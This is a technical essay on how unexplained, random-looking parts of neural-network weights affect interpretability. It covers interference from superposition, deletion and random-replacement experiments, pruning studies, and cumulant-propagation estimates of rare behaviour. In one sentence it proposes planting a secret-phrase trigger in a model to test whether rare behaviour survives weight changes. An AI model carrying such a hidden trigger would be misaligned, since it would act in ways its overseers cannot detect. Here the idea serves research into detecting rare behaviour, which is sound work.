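When one feature in the pentagon is active at strength 1, the ReLU replaces the two readings of −0.81 with zero. An offset of −0.31 also removes the two positive errors. It lowers the true reading to 0.69, but the network can compensate by making the directions longer. The large negative overlaps therefore cause no error when only one feature is active.

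In the extreme case, two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. The network can recover either one perfectly when only that one is active, but if both are active at strength 1, they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. This arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their models tended to give anti-correlated features opposite directions and correlated features perpendicular ones. When there wasn't enough room for perpendicular directions, correlated features tended to lie side by side.

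Such an arrangement can make interference much smaller than it would be with random directions, without making the overlaps look unusual. Suppose 10,000 features fall into 50 topics of 200, and every input activates features from only one topic. A network with 1,000 dimensions could give the 200 features in each topic perpendicular directions. The active features would then not interfere with one another, but pairs from different topics, which make up 98 percent of all pairs, could still overlap like random directions. Without knowing the topics, someone who measured the overlaps would probably conclude that they were random.

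### Interference weights

Overlaps between features also create unwanted connections between them, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They used Elhage and colleagues' toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature active 2 percent of the time. The matrix U = WᵀW gives the effective weight from each feature to itself and to every other feature. Since the network only has to copy its input, each feature should connect only to itself. An explanation of this network would take the identity matrix as S, and R = U − S would consist mostly of interference weights.

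Olah and colleagues trained two copies with different random seeds and compared their effective weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still didn't match between the two copies. Olah and colleagues call these results very preliminary.

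This is some evidence that interference weights are random-like, because they seem to depend more on the seed than on the task. But even if the interference weights in two networks are unrelated, those within each network can still be related. The 10,000 entries of U come from only 2,000 weights, so they can't all be independent.

In another version, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features that never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because a negative weight does no harm if the ReLU always removes its effect. An estimate that assumed the same variance for every interference weight would therefore be wrong for both kinds of weights.

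Interference is also hard to separate from real connections by size. When the toy network had to learn a more complicated table of connections, the real and interference weights overlapped strongly in size. Putting only the largest weights in S would then leave real connections in R.

### Interference in a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, trained on text and code. They approximated its MLP with a transcoder, a second network whose features are more interpretable, and multiplied out the paths between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million effective weights.

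One of these weights connects the token "IN" to the output "utions". It is the largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the outputs, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever the weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It persists because other paths usually outweigh it, so it has little effect on the final probabilities.

Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changed the model's output probabilities. For samples of the weights, they also measured how much removing each one changed the loss. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. Nearly all the weights with the largest effects were helpful, and the effects of harmful weights were at least ten times smaller than the largest helpful effects.

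For "IN", the effective weights had a nearly bell-shaped histogram, but their effects on the output varied by ten orders of magnitude. These effects depend on which tokens and features occur together and on what the other paths do at the same time.

One feature, which responds to new lines in computer code, receives a large input from a token's position through two paths, one direct and one through attention. As one input rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99, so their sum stays nearly constant. If we assumed the paths were independent, we would add their variances and greatly overestimate the effect of position on the feature.

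### When interference is useful

Interference can also help a network recover features that tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), small networks learned to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. The word "December" helped the networks reconstruct "Christmas" because the two words often appear in the same passages. The networks' representations of the months formed a circle, as they do in some language models.

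A simplified version shows how large this contribution can be. Suppose each month's word frequency, measured from its average, follows a smooth wave over the year, and a linear network compresses the twelve values into two. The best network puts the months on a circle and uses weights of (1/6)cos θ between months separated by an angle θ. A sixth of each month's reconstructed value then comes from the month itself, and the other five-sixths is interference from the other eleven months.

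If we assumed the months were independent, we would predict an average interference of zero, with a typical error of 0.37 times the size of a month's value, and would therefore treat most of the signal as noise. Prieto and colleagues show more generally that when the data varies in no more directions than the network has dimensions, the best linear network reconstructs every feature perfectly, and the interference is proportional to the feature.

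Whether a network uses interference in this way depends on how many dimensions it has. Prieto and colleagues tested networks with a ReLU on twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in the same circle. With six to ten, it placed features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, every feature had its own dimension and there was no interference.

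Weight decay also favours useful interference because that arrangement needs smaller weights. To represent 10,000 words separately, a network needs a direction of length about 1 for each word, for a total squared size of about 10,000. A linear network that keeps only the 200 strongest patterns in the data needs a total of 200. In the Wikipedia experiment, words with related meanings formed distinct clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

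*Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model that represents a hand game and a coin toss. The features of the hand game overlap with one another, and so do those of the coin toss, but the two sets don't interfere with each other. These overlaps reflect relationships in the data, so they aren't noise even if an explanation leaves them out.

### Rare combinations of features

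An arrangement that works well on ordinary inputs can fail when features occur in unusual combinations. For example, two features with opposite directions cancel if an input activates both.

Even random overlaps can cause large errors if the input is chosen to exploit them. With 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, activating the 20 features that overlap most positively with feature j produces a total interference of about 2.0, twice what feature j contributes at full strength. The usual estimate of 0.14 fails here because it assumes the input is chosen independently of the overlaps.

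Stevinson and colleagues argue that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, can exploit such combinations. They trained small linear networks with more classes than dimensions and used the overlaps between classes to calculate the most damaging change to each input. They then searched for damaging changes with a standard gradient-based attack. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the calculated changes and those found by the attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with about zero for random changes.

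The overlaps can be similar in different networks if the data is similar. In the same artificial setting, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5 to 98 percent as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike. Olah and colleagues instead found independent interference weights, probably because their features were uncorrelated, so the random seed determined the arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues also found signs of the mechanism in image classifiers, although they note that superposition isn't the only cause of adversarial examples.

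Features may also combine in ways that adding up their pairwise overlaps would not predict. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of steering vectors, which are directions that change a language model's behaviour when added to its activations. Each vector worked for its own task, but their sum made the model do a third, unrelated task.

### Do neurons mix features less than researchers assumed?

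Recent work suggests that individual neurons mix unrelated features much less than researchers had assumed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model interpretable.

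Cammarata argues that much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that gradually come to detect related things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Counting poles separately also makes neurons look less mixed, because a neuron that represented one feature with positive activations and an unrelated one with negative activations, as in the toy models' opposite pairs, would count as two clean poles.

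In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it added the name "John" in both cases.

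Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that removing most of a model's weak neuron activations also has little effect on its loss. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing the weakest 92.2 percent at each step raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. However, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models with the same limit on the loss and found that larger models need more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5 percent of its neurons and the smallest needed 37.9 percent, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons.

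These findings are good evidence against heavy mixing within neurons, but they don't rule out superposition elsewhere. As Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a neuron adds its activation times a fixed list of numbers, its output direction, to the residual stream. Turner and colleagues' small transformer has 1,024 neurons but only 256 numbers in its residual stream. Even if every neuron had a single clear job, the typical overlap between their output directions would be at least 0.054, assuming each neuron has a separate direction and all have equal length. Random directions would give 0.063, so having single-job neurons hardly reduces this source of interference.

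### What this changes for the residual

If neurons are mostly clean, an explanation can use them directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into features but adds errors of its own). More of the weights could then go into S, and less of R would come from mixing within neurons. But R would still contain interference from the residual stream, and estimates of it based on the presumption of independence can be too high or too low. For 20 active features in 1,000 dimensions, the estimate is always about 0.14, but the actual interference could be zero for features from one topic or 2.0 for an adversarial input.

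Interference can also repeat from layer to layer. If two features keep the same directions in the residual stream, every layer that reads one feature along that feature's direction picks up the same overlap with the other. Over 30 readings, the errors add up to 30 times the overlap, compared with about 5.5 times if each layer's interference were independent. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes this repetition plausible. Training could reduce the accumulated error by adjusting how later layers read the features, but that adjustment would itself be a correlation between layers.

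## What happens when the unexplained part is removed or replaced with random numbers?

The most direct test of the presumption of independence is to keep the explained part of the weights, S, replace the residual R with random numbers of the same size, and see whether the network behaves as before. Researchers have rarely done this, and have far more often deleted weights that look random. The results seem to conflict, since deletion sometimes does little harm, sometimes ruins the network and sometimes makes it more accurate.

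### Deletion, random replacement and the worst case

Deleting the residual R shows whether the network performs as well without it. Replacing R with matched random numbers shows whether its particular values matter. Worst-case replacement, which Gross and colleagues relied on for their proofs, shows the most damage a residual of that size could do. For an n-by-n residual with total size F and an input of length 1, random entries typically move any one output by F/n, while the most damaging entries move it by F. At width 4,096, the worst case is 4,096 times as large, so a network could fail a worst-case test even if its actual residual is harmless.

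Deletion and random replacement can also give different results. Suppose a network has a single output, and R adds a contribution to it that averages zero over inputs. Part of this contribution, with variance a, corrects some of S's error. The rest, with variance b, is unrelated noise. Deleting R raises the average squared error by a because the correction is lost, and lowers it by b because the noise is gone, for a net change of a − b. Replacing R with random numbers of the same size also adds fresh noise with variance a + b, so the error ends up 2a higher than in the original network.

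| What R contributes | Change in error after deletion | Change after random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Only noise (a = 0, b = 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Correction and noise equally (a = b = 1) | 0 | +2 |
| Only a correction (a = 1, b = 0) | +1 | +2 |

If deleting R, the unexplained part of the weights, leaves the error unchanged, half of R may still be signal. If R is noise, deleting it should slightly improve the network. Replacing R with random numbers is the better test of whether R is noise, because the resulting change in error depends only on a, the part of R that is correlated with what the network has to learn.

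We can't learn much about rare behaviour from either test if we look only at average accuracy. Two networks that are each right on 85 percent of inputs can disagree on 30 percent of them if they make their mistakes on different inputs. A behaviour that appears on one input in a million can change average accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points, and a test set of 50,000 inputs has only about a 5 percent chance of including such an input.

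### Pruning by the Marchenko–Pastur law

Pruning means removing weights from a network, usually to make it smaller or faster. Leonid Berlyand and colleagues have used the Marchenko–Pastur law to decide what to remove. They model each weight matrix as R + S, where R is independent noise and S is a signal with few strong directions. They treat singular values below the law's upper edge as likely to belong to R.

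Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Every seven epochs in the main experiments, they fitted the law to each matrix and, where the fit was good enough, deleted some of the singular values below the edge. The deletions hardly changed training accuracy at the time, and the pruned networks ended up far more accurate than unpruned ones.

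The gain is less impressive than it looks because the ordinary networks reached only 70 to 85 percent accuracy on MNIST, where simple networks usually exceed 97 percent. Berlyand and colleagues attribute the improvement to easier training. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the improvement isn't evidence that the deleted part was noise. They deleted the small singular values gradually and warn that removing all of them could leave a network unable to learn.

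Small singular values are harder to remove from networks that have finished training. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025) worked with vision transformers, which are transformers that process images. In the smaller of their two main models, about 89 percent of the singular values lay below the edge on average. But deleting small singular values "significantly degraded" performance, so they instead set small individual weights and small entries of the singular vectors to zero. They used the spectrum to decide how much to remove from each matrix.

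Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, compared several methods on one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which had 85.11 percent accuracy on ImageNet before pruning. They trained it for one epoch after each round of pruning. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Method | Half the weights removed | 70 percent removed |
|---|---|---|
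| Remove the smallest weights | 81.67 | 67.44 |
| Thin out the part below the Marchenko–Pastur edge | 82.57 | 71.53 |
| Remove too many weights, then restore the most useful | 83.27 | 77.94 |

The spectrum helps identify weights the network can lose, since choosing weights with it works better than removing the smallest ones. But restoring useful weights helps more at high sparsity. Berlyand and colleagues call removing everything below the edge "too coarse" for these networks, and they don't claim that everything there is noise.

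The next table lists the main results of the three papers. The results in the 2026 rows come from a hybrid method that first removes the smallest weights and later switches to removing and restoring.

| Network and data | Weights removed | Accuracy without pruning | Accuracy with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (2023) | 43–49% | About 70–85% | About 98.5%, pruned during training |
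| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST (2023) | About 44% | About 65–70% | About 89%, pruned during training |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet (2025) | 30% | 85.1% | 84.0%, or 84.5% after one more epoch |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet (2025) | 30% | 85.85% | About 85.0%, or 85.85% after one more epoch |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet (2025) | 50% | 85.85% | 84.48% after 12 more epochs |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet (2026) | 50% | 85.11% | 83.37%, with training after each round |
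| DeiT-Tiny, ImageNet (2026) | 50% | 72.21% | 67.74%, with training after each round |

Most of these figures come from networks that were trained further, which lets the remaining weights make up for what the network lost. The two figures obtained without further training are the clearest evidence for the premise, and they show small losses after 30 percent of the weights were removed. However, the removed weights were the smallest ones, which matter little in most networks, rather than the random-looking bulk as a whole.

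The papers also contain theorems showing that if R is independent of the rest of the network, removing it from a wide enough layer hardly changes the outputs. Berlyand and colleagues add that without weight decay, another random matrix could replace R without changing the loss. But these theorems assume independence, so they can't be evidence for it.

Another of their theorems suggests that less noise should survive training than the spectra imply. Weight decay penalizes the total squared size of the weights. If R is independent noise, removing it lowers this penalty and barely changes the outputs, so a network at a minimum of the loss should have almost no such R left. A large random-looking bulk in a fully converged network with weight decay is therefore probably not independent noise. But real training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so some noise may remain.

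### Deleting slices of the spectrum

Staats and colleagues deleted singular values from trained language models without retraining them. They sorted each matrix's singular values by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They then deleted one group at a time from every matrix of a given type in Pythia and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token.

Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller values did less damage. But in the up- and down-projection matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle. In the final version of the paper, Staats and colleagues report that deleting the singular values that depart from the random-matrix prediction, at either end, raised perplexity far more than deleting values from the bulk.

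A small singular value can matter because its effect also depends on the input. For an input x, a piece with singular value σ and input direction v adds σ(v·x) along its output direction. If the activations vary ten times as much along v as along other directions, a singular value of 0.3 there has as much effect as a value of 3 elsewhere. This would fit the overlap that Staats and colleagues found between the smallest singular vectors and the main directions of the activations.

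The effect of deleting the smallest singular values also depends on the matrix's shape. In a square random matrix, the smallest tenth of the singular values account for only about 0.08 percent of the total squared size, so deleting them changes almost nothing. In a random matrix with four times as many rows as columns, the shape of BERT's up-projection matrices, they account for about 3 percent.

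Fine-tuning can make small singular values more important. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning changed final accuracy by no more than the normal variation between runs, but deleting them after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy.

These results mildly support the premise, since they suggest that the middle of the spectrum is the most expendable part. But a network can depend heavily even on a part that is perfectly random. Staats and colleagues trained two small image networks on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally and reached 53.5 percent accuracy, and the other had its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights and reached 46 percent. The researchers then deleted singular values making up 80 percent of the total in those two layers. The ordinary network still scored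 about 50 percent, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance. Its later layers had adapted to those particular random numbers, as with Zhang, Bengio and Singer's frozen blocks.

### When deletion improves a model

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that deleting small components can make a language model more accurate. Their method, LASER, keeps only the largest components of a single weight matrix, sometimes discarding as many as 99 percent of the components. They tested it on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using questions from CounterFact, a dataset of facts such as people's native languages. The best deletion raised accuracy from 13.1 to 24.0 percent without further training.

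The discarded small pieces of the matrix must contain something that the model learned, even though deleting them improved its answers. When Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only these pieces, it often answered with common words such as "the" and "of", or with wrong answers of the right type, which random numbers would not produce. They suggest that the small pieces encode answers that conflict with the correct one. Most of the questions that the model answered correctly only after the deletion concerned facts that were rare in the training data.

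Common words are a sensible default when predicting ordinary text, so the same pieces could be harmful on CounterFact and useful elsewhere. GPT-J's perplexity on its training data got slightly worse, rising from 4.8 to 5.0. In the squared-error example, this would mean a − b was probably negative for CounterFact questions and positive for ordinary text.

Sharma and colleagues also chose which matrix to change and how much of it to delete by searching for what worked best on a fifth of the questions, then measured accuracy on the rest. This measures the improvement fairly, but it doesn't show what a typical deletion does. Deleting small pieces from the early MLP layers made the model worse. The gains varied too. Llama 2 improved only from 35.6 to 37.6 percent on CounterFact, and GPT-J did not improve at all on HotPotQA, another set of questions.

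These experiments seem to conflict mostly because their methods differ. Berlyand and colleagues mostly retrained their networks after pruning. Staats and colleagues deleted the same slice from every matrix of a type and measured the loss on general text, while Sharma and colleagues picked one favourable matrix and measured answers to particular questions. Staats and colleagues add that fine-tuning explains some of the disagreement about small singular values. Sharma and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, but an earlier compression study fine-tuned its models before compressing them and found small singular values essential.

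### The same test on activations

Researchers have come closer to a matched replacement test with activations. They often explain these with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite an activation vector x as

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where b is a fixed offset and the dᵢ are learned directions, often many thousands of them. For any one input, only a few of the strengths fᵢ are above zero. Here x̂ corresponds to S, and the error x − x̂ corresponds to the residual.

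In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced each activation x in GPT-2 with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction, x̂, or with a random point at the same distance from x. Using x̂ changed the model's next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as using the random point, depending on the layer. The two effects should have been similar if the reconstruction error behaved like noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) cites this result as evidence that the errors are "pathological".

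The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random point differs from x mostly in directions the model hardly uses. Later in 2024, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim repeated the comparison with random changes that better matched the distribution of real activations (*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*). With this baseline, the autoencoder's errors no longer looked unusually harmful. Errors can therefore do more damage than random ones of equal size simply because they lie in the directions where real activations vary, so an estimate that assumed equal noise in every direction would still be wrong.

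Engels and colleagues found more direct evidence that the errors depend on the data. A linear rule applied to x could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders also had large errors on mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones. Some of the linear predictability could be trivial, though. An autoencoder that made every feature 10 percent too weak would leave an error of about x/10, which a linear rule could predict. Engels and colleagues suggest that the part of the error that a linear rule can't predict may be different in kind, because the autoencoder introduces some errors itself.

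The residual also depends on which autoencoder we use. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) trained autoencoders from different random seeds on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error levelled off within 20 epochs. At that point, the directions learned in different runs matched no better than random ones, but the match kept improving for more than 1,000 epochs. Two autoencoders can therefore leave equally small residuals even when they have learned different directions.

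Evidence about activations applies only partly to weights. A weight residual R is a fixed matrix, so similar inputs x and x′ produce similar errors Rx and Rx′, even if R's entries are independent. Gurnee's random errors had no such relation, and errors that repeat over many tokens can accumulate when attention combines them. Unlike a weight residual, the errors an autoencoder introduces are not part of the original network.

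### Decomposing the weights directly

Some recent methods split the weights instead of the activations. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. They train a small network to estimate how much each piece matters for a given input. During training, they multiply the pieces that seem unimportant by random factors between 0 and 1, and penalize any resulting change in the output.

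Bushnaq and colleagues' method builds a removal test into the explanation. The test is stricter than a single deletion because the output has to stay the same under many partial deletions. But a partial deletion shrinks a piece of the weights without changing its direction, so the method doesn't show whether a different random matrix would work equally well. They tested the method on toy models whose structure they already knew.

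### The most informative experiment

A good replacement test would fix the explained part of the weights, S, in advance. Without retraining the network, it would then replace the unexplained part, R, with several kinds of random matrix, each of which removes a different relationship.

| Replacement for R | What stays the same | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | Total size | All other structure |
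| Random directions, same singular values | The spectrum | Alignment with the data and other layers |
| RO (rotate the inputs) | The spectrum and output directions | Alignment with the data and earlier layers |
| OR (rotate the outputs) | The length of Rx for every input | Alignment with later layers |

For example, if OR does much more damage than RO, the residual depends mainly on the later layers. Researchers would need to replace the residuals one matrix at a time and then all together, because correlations between two residuals might matter only when both are present.

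Researchers could then compare the trained residual R with, say, 99 random replacements of each kind. If R is random-like, the original network is effectively one more random draw, so it has about a 1 percent chance of having the lowest loss of all 100. An untrained network would be a useful control, since its original residual should not stand out from the replacements. To test rare behaviour, researchers could first train the model to respond unusually to a secret phrase, then check whether that response survives changes to R that preserve average accuracy.

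Nobody appears to have published this experiment for most of a large language model's weights, but several studies have done parts of it. Gross and colleagues replaced the leftover matrices in a Max-of-4 model with random draws, but they compared the size of an error rather than the model's accuracy. Zhang, Bengio and Singer redrew whole layers at random, including whatever those layers had learned. Altaf came closest in a language model by randomizing the directions of the weight changes from post-training, which ruined the model. But those changes contained everything the model had learned in post-training, and a good explanation would have moved much of that into S, the explained part.

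## What does correlated noise do to an estimate that assumes independence?

Correlated noise can make an estimate that assumes independence too high or too low, and it distorts estimates of rare events most. In an example below, correlations too small to notice between any two neurons raise an average output by about a third but make a rare event more than 300 times as likely. The size of the error depends mainly on whether later weights align with the correlations that the estimate leaves out. In a network with independent random weights they almost never do, and cumulant propagation, the best-tested method of this kind, works very well on such networks.

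### How cumulant propagation works

Cumulant propagation estimates a network's average output over Gaussian inputs by calculating how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, rather than by running the network on random inputs, as sampling does.

Wu and colleagues describe each layer's distribution by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' means, second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and higher orders are zero for a Gaussian distribution. The user chooses a highest order K, and the method ignores nearly everything above it. For K = 2, also known as covariance propagation, the steps are:

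1. Start with the inputs, which have mean μ = 0 and a covariance matrix Σ equal to the identity matrix.
2. At each weight matrix W, replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At each nonlinear function, treat the incoming numbers as Gaussian. Calculate each neuron's new mean and variance exactly, and multiply the covariance between two different neurons by the average slope of the function at each of them.
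4. Repeat to the last layer and return its mean.

Take two neurons whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c. After a ReLU, each has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. The average slope is ½, because the ReLU is flat for half the inputs and has slope 1 for the rest, so the method gives a new covariance of c/4. The exact answer is a series that begins

c/4 + c²/(4π)

For c = 0.06, the second term is only about 2 percent of the first, so dropping it changes little. Dropping it would not work for a neuron's own variance, where c = 1 and c/4 gives 0.25 instead of 0.34, so the method calculates variances separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this refinement and a related one, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

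### Why the dropped terms are small in a random network

Cumulant propagation uses the network's actual weights, so if two neurons have correlated weights, their covariance will reflect that correlation. The method relies on independence only for the terms it drops.

In the first layer, the covariance between two neurons is a sum of n products, each containing one weight from each neuron. With weights of variance 2/n, each product is about 2/n in size. The products have unrelated signs, so their sum is about 2/√n in size. Each neuron has a variance of 2, so the correlation is about 1/√n, or 0.06 at a width of 256. Similar counting gives about 1/n for the third-order cumulant of three different neurons, and each further order is smaller by a factor of √n.

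Wu and colleagues proved that for independent random weights and a fixed number of layers, keeping K orders gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K, where n is the network's width. Sampling N inputs gives an error of order 1/N. Ignoring constant factors, keeping three orders at width 256 is therefore as accurate as sampling 256³, or about 17 million, inputs. The proofs cover polynomial activation functions, but in experiments with ReLU networks the error also fell with width at the predicted rate.

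Cumulant propagation can also be faster than sampling. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network, each taking n² time, for a total of n²/ε². The theorem for the basic version of cumulant propagation guarantees the same time. A factorized version, which stores the highest-order cumulants in compressed form, needs only n/ε² when ε² is at most about 1/n², which is n times faster than sampling, apart from constant factors.

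### Depth and the estimation challenge

At a width of 256, the factorized versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code does less well in running time because much of it is inefficient.

The estimate gets less accurate with depth because each layer passes its errors to the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as (L/n)^K for L hidden layers, which roughly matches their measurements. Sampling runs the real network, so its error doesn't increase with depth.

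In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, set a harder test, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. Participants receive a network's weights and estimate the average activation of every neuron in the last layer within a fixed compute budget. All the networks have random weights, though AIcrowd describes trained networks as the ultimate goal. It expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

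In the first phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, so L/n was 1/8. For K = 3, the conjecture predicts an error 512 times as large as with 4 layers. To make cumulant methods more competitive in the second phase, the organizers changed the networks to be 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. This lowers L/n to 1/64, the same as for 4 layers at width 256.

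*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (participant jamesrahenry, 2026) compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling at equal compute. The two methods were about equally accurate at the first phase's width and depth. The depth at which sampling became more accurate rose from under 24 layers at a width of 64 to 48 or more at a width of 1,024. This is further evidence that width helps the analytic method and depth hurts it, as the theory predicts.

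Other entries suggest what the cumulant methods missed. An earlier version of *A technique census of Phase 1* describes one team's finding that neurons close to their switching points tend to switch together, more so in deeper layers. A method that treats neurons separately can't represent this. Another participant traced about 97.5 percent of a Gaussian method's error to roughly 66 of the 256 neurons, all near their switching points.

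A few shared patterns may account for much of the missing information. One team replaced the full set of fourth-order cumulants with at most four patterns of joint variation. According to jamesrahenry, this method's error after 32 layers was 77 percent lower than with K = 3 and 48 percent lower than with K = 4, and it used about 1/200 of the compute that K = 4 needed. Its error was still about eight times that of a good sampling method.

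Correcting one part of an estimate can also make the whole estimate worse. In one participant's carefully tuned method, errors in different parts partly cancelled each other, so replacing the estimated variances with the true ones increased the final error 8.5 times. Errors in an estimate can therefore be correlated even when the weights are not.

### A readout that lines up with the correlations

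No theorem yet covers networks whose weights are correlated. Wu and colleagues list both non-independent weights and trained networks as open problems. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains the difficulty. The method starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the lowest-order departures from it, but in a trained network, particular higher-order departures can become much more important.

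The problem can already arise with covariances, if an estimate leaves them out. Take a layer of 10,000 neurons, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that each pair has a covariance of about 0.004, with a random sign. The next layer contains a readout, a weighted sum of these neurons with weights r₁, r₂ and so on, whose squares add up to 1. If cᵢⱼ is the covariance between neurons i and j, the variance of the readout is

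1 + Σ rᵢrⱼcᵢⱼ

where the sum covers all pairs of different neurons, counted in both orders. An estimate that presumes the neurons are independent sets this sum to zero and gives a variance of 1 for every readout. Mean propagation, the K = 1 version of the method, does essentially this, because it tracks only the means and the average variance.

For a random readout, this is an excellent estimate, because the terms mostly cancel and the true variance is 1.00 give or take 0.006.

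But a readout can also match the pattern of the covariances, so that their contributions to its variance add up. The best match is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, the direction in which the neurons vary most. For a large symmetric matrix of random entries of size 0.004, the largest eigenvalue is about 2 × 0.004 × √10,000 = 0.8. The matching readout therefore has a variance of about 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, while a readout along the direction of least variation has a variance of about 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

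Training can cause this error without changing any covariance. An untrained layer already has directions like these, often stronger ones. If the layer has as many independent inputs as neurons, its covariances are about 0.01, and the variance in its strongest direction is about 4 times the average. This causes no error as long as the next layer's weights are unrelated to that direction.

Gradient descent can align the two because, with squared-error loss, it corrects errors fastest along the directions in which the neurons vary most. In our example, it would correct an error along the top eigenvector nine times as fast as an equal error along the bottom one. Whether the readout ends up aligned depends on what it has to learn.

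Covariance propagation would get the variance of 1.8 right, because it keeps all 50 million covariances. But it drops the third-order cumulants of about 167 billion sets of three different neurons, and a later layer's weights could line up with those instead, causing the same kind of error.

### Why rare-event estimates suffer most

An error in the variance matters little for common events and enormously for rare ones. For a Gaussian readout with variance σ², the chance of exceeding a high threshold t falls roughly as

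exp(−t²/(2σ²))

The variance is in the exponent, where the square of the threshold multiplies any error in the variance. The table gives the chance that each readout in our example exceeds a threshold, assuming the readout is Gaussian.

| Threshold | Least variable readout (variance 0.2) | Random readout (variance 1) | Most variable readout (variance 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 16% | 23% |
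| 2 | 4 in a million | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 billion | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 3 in 10²⁹ | 3 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The presumption of independence gives the middle column for all three readouts. For the most variable readout, it underestimates the chance of exceeding 1 by less than a third, but it underestimates the chance of exceeding 5 by a factor of about 340. If a ReLU follows that readout, the average output is about 34 percent higher than the estimate. An estimate can therefore be fairly good for average outputs and still be useless for ruling out rare behaviour.

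Partial alignment also makes the estimate too low. If a quarter of a readout's squared length lies along the top eigenvector and the rest is random, its variance is about 1.2, and the readout exceeds 5 about nine times as often as the estimate predicts.

The estimate is too pessimistic when correlated contributions cancel. The least variable readout will never exceed 5 in practice, but the presumption of independence still gives this a chance of 3 in 10 million. Networks contain such cancellations, such as the two nearly opposite paths that Turner and colleagues found in their small transformer. A developer relying on the estimate might then spend effort preventing something the network can't do.

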